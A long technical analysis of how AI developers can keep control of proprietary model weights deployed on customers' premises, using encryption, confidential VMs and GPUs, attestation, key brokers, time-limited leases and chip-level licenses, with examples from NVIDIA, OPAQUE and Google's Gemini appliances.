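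The cases also suggest that protection is harder to defeat when it depends on a secret key than when it only checks for permission. A KMS server only gives permission, which any program can imitate, so one fake server was enough to activate Windows for anybody who downloaded it. An AACS player needed a secret key to open the disc, so crackers had to extract another key after each revocation. A developer that encrypts the weights and sends the key only on request would gain the same advantage, as long as the customer couldn't copy the key or the decrypted weights.

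## Encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to verified hardware

A model with 70 billion parameters (another name for weights), stored at 16 bits, or two bytes, each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If the insurer's developer encrypts that file with a 256-bit key, nobody can use the file without the key, which is only 32 bytes long. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 10^51 years, on average, to find it. Withholding the key therefore disables every copy encrypted with it. If the developer encrypts each customer's copy with a different key, it can cut off the insurer without affecting anyone else. A fake activation server, like those used to pirate Windows, wouldn't help the insurer because it wouldn't have the key.

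On an ordinary server, the insurer's administrators could copy the key or the decrypted weights from memory once the developer released the key. Before sending the key, the developer needs evidence that the insurer's machine has a genuine protected area that the administrators can't read. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that shields code and data even from the machine's administrator, is meant to provide both the protected area and the evidence.

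### Virtual machines that the host can't read

A hypervisor creates the virtual machines (VMs) on a server and divides processor time and memory among them. Normally the hypervisor, and anyone who controls it, can read everything in a VM's memory.

AMD and Intel both sell server processors that can keep a server's administrator from reading the data in a VM's memory. AMD's technology, SEV-SNP, has been available since 2021 and Intel's, TDX, since 2023 (Misono, Stavrakakis et al., 2025, *Confidential VMs Explained*). Both create confidential VMs, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that never leaves the chip. The processor decrypts data only inside the chip, where it does the arithmetic, so an administrator who reads the memory through the hypervisor gets ciphertext. The processor also prevents the hypervisor from changing that memory unnoticed.

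The hypervisor still decides when the VM runs and can shut it down. A model vendor can run its existing software in a confidential VM without changes. Intel's earlier SGX technology protected only selected parts of an application, and adapting an application to it took much more work.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

Language models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, so a confidential VM would do little to protect the weights if it passed them to an ordinary GPU unencrypted. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell.

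In this mode, the GPU reserves a region of its memory that the host can't read. The VM and the GPU encrypt the data they send each other. According to NVIDIA's release notes for Hopper, this traffic passes through a staging area called a bounce buffer. The host can see the buffer, but it contains only ciphertext.

Large models need several GPUs. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 140-gigabyte model needs at least two. Hopper's multi-GPU mode encrypts the traffic between the VM and the GPUs but not the traffic among the GPUs. Each GPU gets its share of the weights from the VM, so someone who tapped the connections among the GPUs would mostly see intermediate results. That probably threatens the privacy of the insurer's claims more than the secrecy of the model. According to NVIDIA, Blackwell's HGX B200 and B300 servers also encrypt the traffic among up to eight GPUs.

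Customers must also own suitable hardware. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the GPUs and processors NVIDIA has validated for one version of the design. A developer that requires this protection can't sell to customers whose machines are too old for it.

### Evidence from the chip

Before the developer sends the key, it needs to know what is running on a machine it can't inspect. The evidence starts with hashes, which are short numbers computed from files. Any change to a file produces a different hash. As a confidential VM starts, the system hashes the software it loads. These hashes are called measurements. In NVIDIA's design, they cover the operating system's kernel, the drivers, the program that runs the model and any settings that affect security. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* says that changing any of these produces new measurements, which somebody must approve before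 the VM can get the production keys again.

The processor signs the measurements with a private key. The GPU signs its own report with a key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacturing and that no software can read. A remote party can check both signatures against the manufacturers' certificates. This procedure is called remote attestation.

Attestation shows which software started and on what hardware, but doesn't show that the software is safe. If the developer's approved image let administrators log in, the insurer's staff could copy the weights, and attestation would still succeed. NVIDIA's design therefore disables interactive login. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* also requires every component that can access readable weights, prompts or answers to run inside the attested boundary.

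### One launch at the insurer

NVIDIA's reference architecture (a detailed design that other companies can copy) covers proprietary models on customers' own machines, and NVIDIA last updated it on 1 June 2026. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives the order of events. At the insurer, a launch would go like this:

1. The developer builds and signs a VM image, encrypts the 140 gigabytes of weights and writes a release policy that states which software and hardware it accepts. It puts the key and the policy in a key management service.
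2. The insurer's administrators configure the server and the GPU's confidential mode, then start the VM from the developer's image. The weights are still encrypted.
3. A service called the verifier sends the VM a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. The VM collects evidence from the processor and the GPU, along with its own measurements, all tied to that nonce.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values, which are the measurements of the approved software and firmware.
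6. The key broker, the service that releases or refuses the key, confirms who is asking and what the verifier found. It then sends the key to the VM over a secure channel.
7. The VM decrypts the weights inside protected memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link.
8. The model starts answering the insurer's requests.

The verifier and the broker stop several simple attacks. If an administrator adds a login program to the image, the measurements no longer match. If he reuses the evidence from an earlier successful launch, it contains the wrong nonce. The verifier also rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features, unapproved GPU states and evidence that relies on revoked certificates.

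The broker must also ensure that only the VM that supplied the evidence can read the model's key. Otherwise an administrator could let the genuine VM answer the challenge and intercept the key on its way back. Commonly, the VM creates a key pair in protected memory and includes the public key in the evidence that the chip signs. The broker encrypts the model's key with that public key, and only the VM holds the private key that can decrypt it.

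The broker can also limit how many machines get the key. AMD's evidence can include an identifier unique to the chip, so a developer could accept only the insurer's four servers. The identifier is much harder to fake than the MAC address in a node-locked license.

The exchange adds little to the startup time. Reading and decrypting the weights alone takes 28 seconds at five gigabytes per second.

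### What each party controls

NVIDIA's design gives each party limited powers, which NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out in a table. Shortened and in plainer terms, it reads:

| Party | What it controls | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, VM image, key-release policy | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Enterprise data owner | Approved users, data handling and retention | Readable weights, keys or model internals |
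| Platform operator | Host, firmware, network, storage | Readable weights, keys or decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Startup and attestation software | Production keys, unless it runs the key-release service |
| Application developer | The application, its prompts and access rights | Readable weights or model keys |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verification and release policies, key storage | Control of the host or VM, by default |
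| End user | Prompts and files | Model internals or administrative control |

The insurer owns the data, runs the servers, employs the users and probably writes the application. So the developer can't count on the platform operator to restrain the data owner, as it might if an independent cloud company ran the machines. The developer's control depends on the chips and on whoever runs the key-release service.

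According to NVIDIA, its design also prevents the developer from seeing the model's inputs and outputs. This is a selling point for a bank or an insurer, but it means the developer can't check the traffic for signs of misuse, as it could if it hosted the model itself. It would have to learn of a breach in some other way, such as from an audit or an employee of the customer, before it had a reason to revoke access.

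NVIDIA says the design protects against administrators who read the VM's memory, take unencrypted weights from a disk or attach standard debugging tools. It does not cover physical attacks or side channels, indirect signs such as timing or power use that can reveal secret data. Customers rarely get near the machines in a cloud data center, but the insurer owns its servers and can open them at any time, so physical attacks are an obvious threat to a self-hosted model.

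The design also doesn't protect against flaws in the program that runs the model. A bug might let the insurer read memory it shouldn't by sending a carefully written request, and it can send as many requests as it likes. Attestation wouldn't reveal the bug, because the approved program would still have the right measurements. The developer would have to find the bug, approve a corrected image and stop releasing the key to the old one.

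The last group of exclusions concerns availability. The platform operator can cut the power, block the network or refuse to launch the VM. This would worry a customer that depends on somebody else's servers, but usually not a developer trying to revoke a model, because cutting the power or refusing to launch the VM keeps the model from running. However, a VM that already has the key can keep running after the operator blocks the network.

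### Who runs the key service

The developer's power to revoke depends on who runs the broker. If the developer runs it, the developer can refuse the insurer by changing one policy, and from then on the insurer can't start any copy of the weights. But an honest customer also can't restart the model while its connection to the broker is down.

In NVIDIA's step-by-step description, the key management service runs on the customer's premises, which avoids that problem. The security company Fortanix supplies the attestation and key services in NVIDIA's example and offers both on-premises and online versions, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*. Air-gapped customers need the on-premises version and must also store the reference data for their GPUs in advance.

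An on-premises key service lets the customer keep working without contacting the developer, as NVIDIA's on-site license server does, but the customer doesn't have to control it. The developer could keep the administrator rights or give them to a company such as Fortanix, and it could store the key in a hardware security module, a device built to use keys without revealing them. The insurer's staff would then have the machine in their building but wouldn't have the rights to release the key.

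Revocation could still fail, because the developer has to reach the key service to change its policy. If the insurer cuts that connection, the service would keep releasing the key to any VM that passes the old checks. NVIDIA also warns that its design doesn't protect against a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. If the developer lets the insurer's own staff administer the service, they could approve the insurer's requests for the key.

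It also matters who controls the reference values, because a customer that can edit the list of approved software could add an altered image that copies the weights. In NVIDIA's design for VMs, the model owner defines these values. In its *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across many servers, the platform operator and the software supplier register them. That may be harmless if the developer must approve the entries, but if the platform operator is also the customer, the developer should insist on signing every change.

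The Kubernetes design also separates checking evidence from releasing keys. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the key broker forwards the VM's evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with known-good values. The attestation service can pass part of this work to online verification services run by NVIDIA or Intel. A site that relies on those services needs an outside connection at startup, even if its key broker is on the premises.

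The broker's log can later serve as evidence. In NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, the broker records whether it released or denied each key, along with the request and the policy version. If the insurer's servers request the key five times after the revocation date, the developer can show that somebody tried to restart the model. As with license records, the log is better evidence if the customer doesn't hold the only copy.

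### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

NVIDIA's architecture is built around its own GPUs. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), the open specification released in September 2026, gives a model's builder a common way to state the conditions for decrypting its weights on somebody else's infrastructure. The builder may be an AI developer or a company that has adapted an open model to its own data. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, told Pogorelec that the standard "protects the model from the customer", whereas existing products protect the customer from the model.

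The procedure is close to NVIDIA's. The protected workload asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. The processor's evidence, and the GPU's where the builder requires it, ties together the challenge, the measurement of the workload and a transport key created for that launch. The broker checks that the evidence is fresh, that its signatures are valid, and that the certificates behind them are valid and have not been revoked. It then seals the decryption key so that only that workload can open it. The builder can withdraw access later if its conditions are no longer met.

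OPAQUE published a developer preview of WCM with a Python software kit and 91 tests in four levels. The tests check whether the reference code follows the protocol's rules. For example, a broker would violate the central rule if it released a key when the workload didn't match the policy.

All 91 tests pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key, so it has no protected memory and no real secret. Passing the tests makes mistakes in the protocol's logic less likely, but it doesn't establish whether a real GPU's evidence would verify correctly or whether the weights would stay protected on a particular server. Builders have to test that separately on the machines they plan to use.

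OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence that the protocol works with real chips, although it comes from OPAQUE itself. The AMD and Intel tests took place in data centers where customers can't touch the hardware, while WCM is meant for infrastructure that customers control. OPAQUE reports that two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Identical builds could let outsiders check that the package they download matches the published code, but they are little evidence of how well the protection works.

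The specification can't fix a failure in the underlying hardware. An attacker who extracts a signing key from a chip can forge evidence with a valid signature, which the broker can't distinguish from genuine evidence. OPAQUE acknowledges this and cites published research on physical attacks.

Some model vendors already protect their weights this way, without a common standard. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI, which use the technology on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, and the speech-model company Deepgram, which uses it with Fortanix at regulated companies. These examples suggest that vendors find the technology practical, but they come from NVIDIA's advertising, which doesn't say whether any of the vendors has revoked a model this way.

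### How much speed the protection costs

Encryption slows a model down in two main ways, according to NVIDIA. Each time the processor gives the GPU a piece of work, it has to send the instructions securely, which adds a roughly fixed delay and so matters more for small pieces of work. Data also moves more slowly between the processor and the GPU because both ends have to encrypt and decrypt it.

NVIDIA measured the effect with Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, on an HGX B300 server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs and Intel's TDX. It ran the model with confidential mode off and on, and varied the prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. Every answer had 1,024 tokens (word fragments). The table shows how much output per GPU fell at four of the seven loads NVIDIA tested.

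| Simultaneous requests | Loss with prompts of 1,024 tokens | Loss with prompts of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Across all seven loads, the average loss was about 4.9% for the shorter prompts and 2.8% for the longer ones. NVIDIA summarizes the results as performance "up to 98%" of normal, but in the worst case the model produced only 92.5% of its normal output. A customer that needed 100 GPUs at that load would need 109 with the protection on.

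These figures describe a model that is already producing a steady stream of answers. NVIDIA says it also measured the time to the first token but publishes no results for it. The slower link to the GPU might affect that delay more, at least for long prompts. NVIDIA also used software that it and others had recently adjusted for confidential mode, including SGLang, the program that served the model. An insurer that runs older software may lose more speed.

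There is less independent evidence. Studies such as *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured language models on the older Hopper GPUs. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026), Verma and Drean found earlier public measurements only for single Hopper GPUs, apart from one paper on several Hopper GPUs together. They published what they believe are the first public benchmarks of Blackwell. Their company, Tinfoil, runs every model it offers in confidential mode, so it bears the slowdown itself but also has an interest in showing that the slowdown is acceptable. For large models on current servers, the evidence therefore still comes mainly from companies that sell the protection or depend on it.

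Maintenance may be a bigger burden than the lost speed. The insurer's staff can't log in to the VM to find out why it is slow, and they can't install a new driver in it without changing its measurements. The developer has to approve each update before the VM can get the key again. If the developer is slow to approve a security patch, the insurer has to choose between leaving a known flaw in place and losing the model at the next restart.

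### The next launch and the one already running

Once the developer tells the broker to refuse the insurer, the insurer's encrypted copies cannot start again unless a VM has saved the key. AMD's processors can give a VM a storage key derived from the chip and the VM's measurements. If the developer's image used that storage key to save the model's key on disk, the same image could restart on the same machine without asking the broker. NVIDIA's design allows readable weights in the VM's encrypted storage only when the policy permits it, and it cleans up temporary readable files at shutdown. A developer that wants to be able to revoke access should forbid saving either the key or the readable weights, which means every restart needs the broker.

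Refusing the key doesn't stop a VM that already holds it, just as it doesn't stop a running instance on an ordinary server. NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event". This avoids delaying individual requests, but it also means the VM may never contact the broker again while it runs.

The memory protection that keeps out the insurer's administrators also keeps out the developer's, so the developer can't remove the key from a running VM unless it has built a way to do so into the image. An insurer preparing for a dispute could start spare VMs while the broker still approves them, unless the developer limits how many machines may hold the key at once. To stop a VM that is already running, the developer has to make its permission expire and require new evidence before renewing it.

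## Keys that expire, and the clocks that decide when

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists tests for customers to run before they put a protected model into service. In one test, the model's provider disables the key, and decryption should then fail "during boot or startup". The list has no test for a VM that is already running and so no longer requests the key.

A lease on the key closes this gap. The broker releases the key for a fixed period, and the VM has to supply fresh evidence to get another period. To make this work, the developer builds a small program, a lease agent, into the VM image:

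1. At launch, the agent obtains the key from the broker, together with the length of the lease.
2. It decrypts the weights into protected memory and writes neither the key nor the readable weights to disk.
3. Well before the lease ends, it collects new evidence from the processor and the GPU and requests a renewal.
4. If the lease and any grace period end without a renewal, it stops the model, erases the key and the weights from memory, and shuts down the VM.

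The fourth step has to remove both the key and the decrypted weights, and it has to clear the weights from the GPU's memory as well as the VM's, because a running model can continue without the key as long as it has the weights.

An ordinary license check works similarly, but the insurer's administrators can replace the program that performs it. A confidential VM prevents them from replacing the agent inside it, so the lease is about as strong as the VM's protection.

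### How long a stop takes

A lease has a length L, a time between renewals R and a grace period G. Suppose the insurer's server renews its lease at 9:00 on Monday 1 June, with L = 7 days, R = 1 day and G = 2 days. Five minutes later the developer decides to revoke. Every renewal attempt from 9:00 on Tuesday fails. The lease ends on Monday 8 June, and the model stops when the grace period ends at 9:00 on Wednesday 10 June, almost nine days after the decision. If the developer had decided at 8:55 on Tuesday, the model would have stopped at the same moment, eight days and five minutes after the decision.

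In general, the time to stop ranges from L − R + G, when the decision comes just before the next renewal is due, to L + G, when it comes just after a renewal.

By the same reasoning, the insurer's server can run without the broker for at least L − R + G, or eight days in this example. The worst case is an outage that begins just before a renewal, when the server has already used R of its lease.

| Lease | L | R | G | Longest time to stop | Outage the model always survives |
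|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 7 days | 1 day | 2 days | 9 days | 8 days |
| Daily | 24 hours | 4.8 hours | none | 24 hours | 19.2 hours |
| Hourly | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | none | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Hourly with grace | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 80 minutes |

The last two columns always differ by R. A developer that wants to be able to stop a model within an hour has to accept that an hour-long outage will stop it too, whatever values the developer picks. But R is easy to shorten, since a renewal is a short exchange of messages. With hourly renewals, a model on the weekly lease would keep running through any outage of up to 8 days and 23 hours and would still stop within 9 days.

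L and G appear only as a sum, so a nine-day lease without a grace period would stop the model at the same time as a seven-day lease with two days of grace. The grace period is useful because it gives the software two days to warn the insurer's staff that something is wrong while claims are still going through.

A developer can stop the model sooner for some customers by having the agent shut it down immediately when the broker sends a signed refusal, and wait for the lease to run out only when no reply arrives. An insurer that leaves its connection open would then lose the model within a day of the decision, or within an hour if it renewed hourly, and would still have eight days to repair a broken cable. An insurer that blocks the refusal could keep the model for the full nine days but no longer. The drawback is that a mistaken entry in the broker's policy also takes effect at the next renewal,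 with no grace period.

Short leases also make every customer dependent on the developer's reliability. With the hourly lease in the table, a two-hour fault at the broker would stop the model at every customer. The developer can run several brokers in different places, but a bad software update could still reach all of them.

The formulas assume that the VM stays up. If the insurer's server loses power on the third day of an outage, the key disappears from memory and the server can't get it back until the broker returns, even though five days of the lease and grace period remain. Running the model on four servers helps, since the other three carry on. Saving the key to disk would help more, but restored disks would then create a problem that the agent can't solve without special hardware.

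### What a second attestation adds

Some designs rely on attestation at startup alone. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* covers FLARE, software that lets several organizations train a model together without pooling their data. It assumes that one hardware-backed check of the processor at startup is enough to establish trust in the VM, and leaves continuous attestation to the application. However, it recommends that applications test themselves periodically, and FLARE has a component that repeats the attestation while the system runs.

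Repeating the check does not update the measurements, which describe the software that the VM started with. They stay the same even if the insurer has since exploited a bug. A new report can, however, show that the VM still exists on genuine hardware, which firmware version the machine now runs, and whether the GPU is still in confidential mode.

Leases help with revocation because the broker decides each renewal under the current policy, so the developer can respond to what it learned after the launch. If the developer finds a bug in the approved image, it can stop renewing that image's leases. With attestation only at startup, the old image could run until somebody restarted it.

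NVIDIA's GPUs may offer a second way to enforce an expired lease. The driver keeps a "ready" setting that records whether the system has passed attestation. An NVIDIA operations guide warns administrators not to switch this setting off after attestation, because the driver then fails to load until the whole VM is reset. A lease agent could perhaps switch it off deliberately, but shutting down the VM is simpler and has much the same effect.

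### Who controls the clock

A lease ends when a clock reaches a set time, and the insurer owns the machine that contains the clock. In an ordinary VM, the hypervisor supplies the date at startup and can affect the VM's clock later. An administrator could set the clock back six days, pause the VM so that its clock stops, or save a copy of the entire VM on the first day and restore it whenever the lease runs out. If any of these worked, a seven-day lease could last for years.

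Setting back the date doesn't help the insurer if the agent measures elapsed time. The agent can do this with the processor's timestamp counter, which ticks at a constant rate, but the hypervisor can normally shift or rescale the readings a VM gets. Intel's TDX prevents this by putting the readings under the control of a software module that Intel signs. AMD's SEV-SNP has an option called Secure TSC, which fixes the counter's settings for the life of the VM. Because this is optional, the developer should make the broker refuse VMs that run without it.

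The broker can then grant "seven days" instead of "until 8 June", and the agent counts them on the protected counter. The agent should start counting when it sends the request. If it started when the reply arrived, an administrator who controls the network could gain an extra week by holding back the reply for a week.

Pausing the VM doesn't extend its lease either, because the counter keeps ticking during the pause. But the hypervisor decides which of the VM's virtual processors get to run. If a separate timer program checked the lease, the hypervisor could keep that program from running while the model kept answering requests. It is safer for the model-serving program to read the counter itself before it handles each request.

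Restoring a saved copy of the VM also fails, because the key that encrypts the VM's memory exists only while the VM does, and the processor prevents the hypervisor from putting old contents back. Intel and AMD have both defined ways to move a confidential VM between machines, which would involve copying its memory. The attestation evidence shows whether a VM allows this, so the broker can refuse to give a key to any VM that does.

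These protections are designed to stop an administrator who works through software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone with physical access might slow a clock by changing its temperature or interfering with its power supply, and suggests sensors that detect such conditions and delete the keys. A slightly slow clock would matter little here, since a 1% error adds about two hours to a nine-day limit.

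The timestamp counter can't supply the calendar date, which the agent needs if the insurer's contract ends on 31 December. Ordinary network time messages usually carry no proof of where they came from, so an administrator could set up a time server that gives the wrong date. In protocols such as Roughtime, the VM sends a random number, and the time server signs it together with the current time. The administrator can delay or block the answer but can't forge it, and the agent can measure the delay with the timestamp counter. A VM that already contacts the broker gains little from this, because the broker can put the date in its signed reply.

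### Restarts and counters that can't run backwards

When a VM restarts, its protected count starts again and its memory is lost. To survive a restart without the broker, an agent would have to save its lease on disk, for example as a key with a note that five days remain. The insurer's administrator could copy the disk that day and restore the copy a month later, when the note would still show five days remaining. Encrypting the note doesn't prevent this, because the old copy is genuine and the VM can still decrypt it.

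The simplest way to prevent reuse of an old lease is to save nothing and contact the broker at every start. Where that isn't possible, the VM needs a monotonic counter, which only goes up and keeps its value when the power is off. Each saved lease would carry a number, and each restart or renewal would advance the counter. The agent would then reject a restored lease because its number was too low.

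SEV-SNP and TDX don't give a VM such a counter. The TPM, the security chip on many motherboards, has one, but the VM can reach it only through software and wiring that the insurer controls. The agent would have to confirm that it was communicating with the genuine chip in that server, and the developer would also have to rely on the TPM working correctly.

Building the counter into an AI chip is difficult, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but writing to it is slow and wears it out, so a chip can't record every operation there. It could instead save its count once an hour and use a capacitor (a small store of charge) to write the final value when the power fails. Without a capacitor, the chip could round the count up at each start, so that nobody gains by cutting the power before a save. For rare events, such as activating a license, the chip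 could burn one fuse per event, which is hard to reverse.

### Limiting use instead of time

A developer can avoid relying on clocks by limiting how much work the model does. The agent would count the tokens the model processes and stop the model when the customer has used up its allowance.

Suppose the insurer handles 20,000 claims a month and each takes 3,000 tokens, for a total of 60 million. The developer grants 90 million tokens at a time, and the insurer renews monthly. Tampering with the clock would then achieve nothing, but how long the model kept working after revocation would depend on how fast the tokens were used. If the developer revoked access just after a renewal, the allowance would last 45 days at the normal rate. If the insurer used the model only for the most difficult tenth of its claims, the allowance would last 450 days. Someone who had broken into the server and could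 run the model at 2,000 tokens a second would use up the allowance in 12.5 hours.

A token allowance limits the total value a refusing customer can still get from the model, so it suits disputes over money. It works less well when the model has a dangerous fault, because a few thousand tokens may be enough to cause harm. A developer could combine the allowance with a time limit and stop the model when either runs out.

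The token count has the same weakness as a saved lease. If the VM keeps it on disk, restoring an old copy of the disk brings back tokens that have since been used. The developer can cancel any remaining tokens at each restart and require a new grant, but an honest customer with unreliable electricity would then need many new grants.

### Renewing a lease without a network

If the insurer's machines have no outside connection, an employee can still carry the renewal by hand. The agent writes its evidence and a random number to a file, which the employee takes to a connected computer. The developer's broker returns a renewal that only that VM can use, and the employee carries it back. Customers with isolated networks already have procedures for moving files this way. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* tells customers to download the platform's software on a connected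 machine, take it across on a portable drive, and verify it with checksums.

The courier's schedule then sets R. With a monthly trip and a 45-day lease, the model would stop within 45 days of a revocation, and the insurer could make a trip up to 15 days late without the model stopping. This would be far too slow for a safety fault unless the developer could also persuade the customer to act.

Some sites won't let any file out, even one that contains only chip identifiers and firmware versions, so the developer would have to send renewals without receiving requests. These renewals couldn't include the VM's random number, so they would need a sequence number and a monotonic counter to prevent reuse, plus a reliable source of the date. A site could take the time from authenticated satellite signals, such as those of Europe's Galileo system, which O'Gara and colleagues discuss as a way to check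 a chip's location. The customer would have to install an antenna, and a secure clock near the chip might still be necessary to detect recorded signals. The developer would also have to make the model stop if the signal disappeared, because otherwise the customer could keep it running by unplugging the antenna.

Restarts need a key service on the premises. The developer could put that service under a lease as well, so that it stops releasing the model's key unless a courier brings a renewal. The key service, rather than the VM, would then need a clock that can be trusted. A hardware security module with its own battery-powered clock could provide the time, as long as only the developer had the right to reset it.

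NVIDIA's design already has a rough time limit of this kind. To verify a GPU's evidence, the attestation service needs reference data from NVIDIA, and NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* allows a site to use a local cache of it. The acceptance tests require attestation to fail if that data has expired. An air-gapped insurer therefore has to bring in new data periodically or become unable to start the model. The limit doesn't affect running VMs, and it works only if the clock on the insurer's verification server is right. The developer doesn't set the limit, since the data comes from NVIDIA and concerns the chips.

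### Two versions of Gemini on customers' premises

Google sells Gemini for customers' own sites in versions at opposite ends of this range. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* explains that in the connected version, the customer buys and maintains a Google-certified server, a Dell machine with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Google supplies and manages the software, which a Google technician installs on site. The model runs in confidential VMs.

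The connected version also requires an uninterrupted internet connection, because Google repeats the attestation through a regular signal that it calls a heartbeat. If the heartbeat fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the VMs shut down until it returns, according to Google Cloud. Google presents this as a rule about failed attestation, not as a way to cut customers off. But if Google stopped answering one customer's server, that customer would presumably lose the model in roughly half an hour. Disconnecting the server from the internet wouldn't prevent this, because the heartbeat would fail then too.

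This makes customers less able to tolerate outages. An internet connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. A hundred interruptions of about five minutes each would never stop the model, but if the downtime came all at once, the insurer would lose the model for more than eight hours. Google tells customers in its documentation to contact their Google representative to resolve attestation failures, so a failure that Google causes may also take a while to fix.

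The appliance that Cirrascale sells can run without any contact with Google between new versions of the model, according to Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, in *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*.

| | Connected version | Appliance sold through Cirrascale |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with Google while running | Constant | None |
| Effect of losing contact | Shutdown after more than 30 minutes | None |
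| What stops a running model | Loss of the heartbeat | Loss of power, or tampering |
| New versions | Google manages the software | Private connection or exchange of the server |
| Who describes it this way | Google's documentation | Cirrascale's chief executive |

The last row affects how far the appliance's protections can be relied on. Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) also reports that the model stays in memory and that the machine turns itself off after an intrusion, but it too attributes this to Cirrascale. Cirrascale's press release (2026) says that Gemini can run fully air-gapped but mentions neither feature, and neither does Google's announcement of the same day, by Sambi. Both features are plausible, since confidential computing can provide most of what Driggers described, but the reports of them rely on one executive's account of a product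 he sells.

It is also unclear which Google product the appliance is based on. Sambi writes that the air-gapped version runs on hardware Google supplies, while Driggers says Cirrascale or the customer owns the machine. His description of a Google-certified Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs fits the connected version's hardware better. The appliance may be a variant for which Google has replaced the heartbeat with something that works offline. If so, that replacement determines whether Google can ever stop the machine, but Driggers didn't describe it.

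Google could build an end date into each appliance and set a new one whenever it exchanges the server. If Google exchanged servers every six months and set each end date seven months ahead, a customer that refused to return its server would lose the model within seven months. Driggers did not mention an end date.

Cirrascale also offers several ways to pay, including a fee per token and a flat fee per appliance. Its management software lets administrators allocate tokens to groups of staff. Charging per token requires counting tokens, and if the protected VM kept the count, it could also enforce an allowance. A count kept in management software that the customer's administrators run would be good enough for billing but not for revocation.

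### Licenses built into the chips

O'Gara and colleagues describe a system that puts the lease into the AI chip itself. Each license is a signed message that allows one chip to do a certain amount of work, such as a number of operations or memory transfers. A meter on the chip counts the work, and when the license runs out, the chip shuts down or slows down until the operator installs a new license. The chip can check the signature without a network connection, because the manufacturer has stored a public key in it.

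The license carries a chip identifier, so it works on only one chip, and a serial number, so it works only once. Operators could still stockpile licenses and use them after a dispute began. O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving the chip a protected real-time clock, so that each license also expires on a set date.

Intel already sells a related feature, Intel On Demand, that unlocks certain functions of its processors when the customer buys a license. The versions for AI governance are at an early stage. The performance counters in current AI chips can't serve as meters, because users can reset them. New chip designs take years to reach customers, and O'Gara and colleagues stress that the chips would have to resist tampering by owners with physical access and plenty of time. Political resistance is likely too. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which gave its agencies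 a way to decrypt phone calls, and concerns about privacy and security flaws kept it from wide use.

A chip license also differs from a lease on a model's key in that its issuer, perhaps a government or the chip's manufacturer, can stop the insurer's GPUs from running anything, including other developers' models. The insurer would probably accept a lease on one model more readily than a lease on its whole data center. And the license doesn't stop anyone from running a copy of the weights on chips that lack the mechanism, and manufacturers are still producing such chips in growing numbers.

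## When the trusted hardware is broken: revoking its keys and restoring trust

A key broker sends the model's key to any machine whose evidence has a valid signature and shows approved software. If the insurer obtained a processor's private signing key, it could forge evidence of a well-protected VM that doesn't exist. The broker would then send the model's key to an ordinary program, which could decrypt the weights and save them to disk. Leases wouldn't help, because the saved copy would run without renewal. The protection therefore depends on how well Intel, AMD and NVIDIA guard their chips' signing keys, and on what anyone can do after a key is stolen.

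### How a processor proves that it is genuine

Intel burns two secret numbers into each server processor during manufacturing. It says it generates one at random and then removes all traces of it from its own systems. Intel keeps a copy of the other in a hardware security module, according to *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of confidential GPUs in Google's cloud by the security firm CENSUS.

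The processor derives further keys from these secrets. An attestation key signs the evidence about a VM, and a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), unique to each processor, signs the attestation key. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK. A verifier checks each signature in this chain back to Intel's root certificate, which it already has. If they are all valid, it concludes that the evidence came from a genuine Intel processor.

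A genuine processor may still have a known flaw, so the verifier also needs to know which patches the machine has. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Manufacturers assign a security version number to each updatable part of the TCB and raise it when they fix a security flaw. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide, a verifier can check the level of every TCB component.

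A version number would be useless if a machine with old firmware could lie about it. AMD prevents this by tying the signing key to the version, as Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain. Each chip contains a secret root seed S. In simplified form, for a single firmware component with version v (a number from 0 to 255), the chip derives the key

K_v = H^(255−v)(S),

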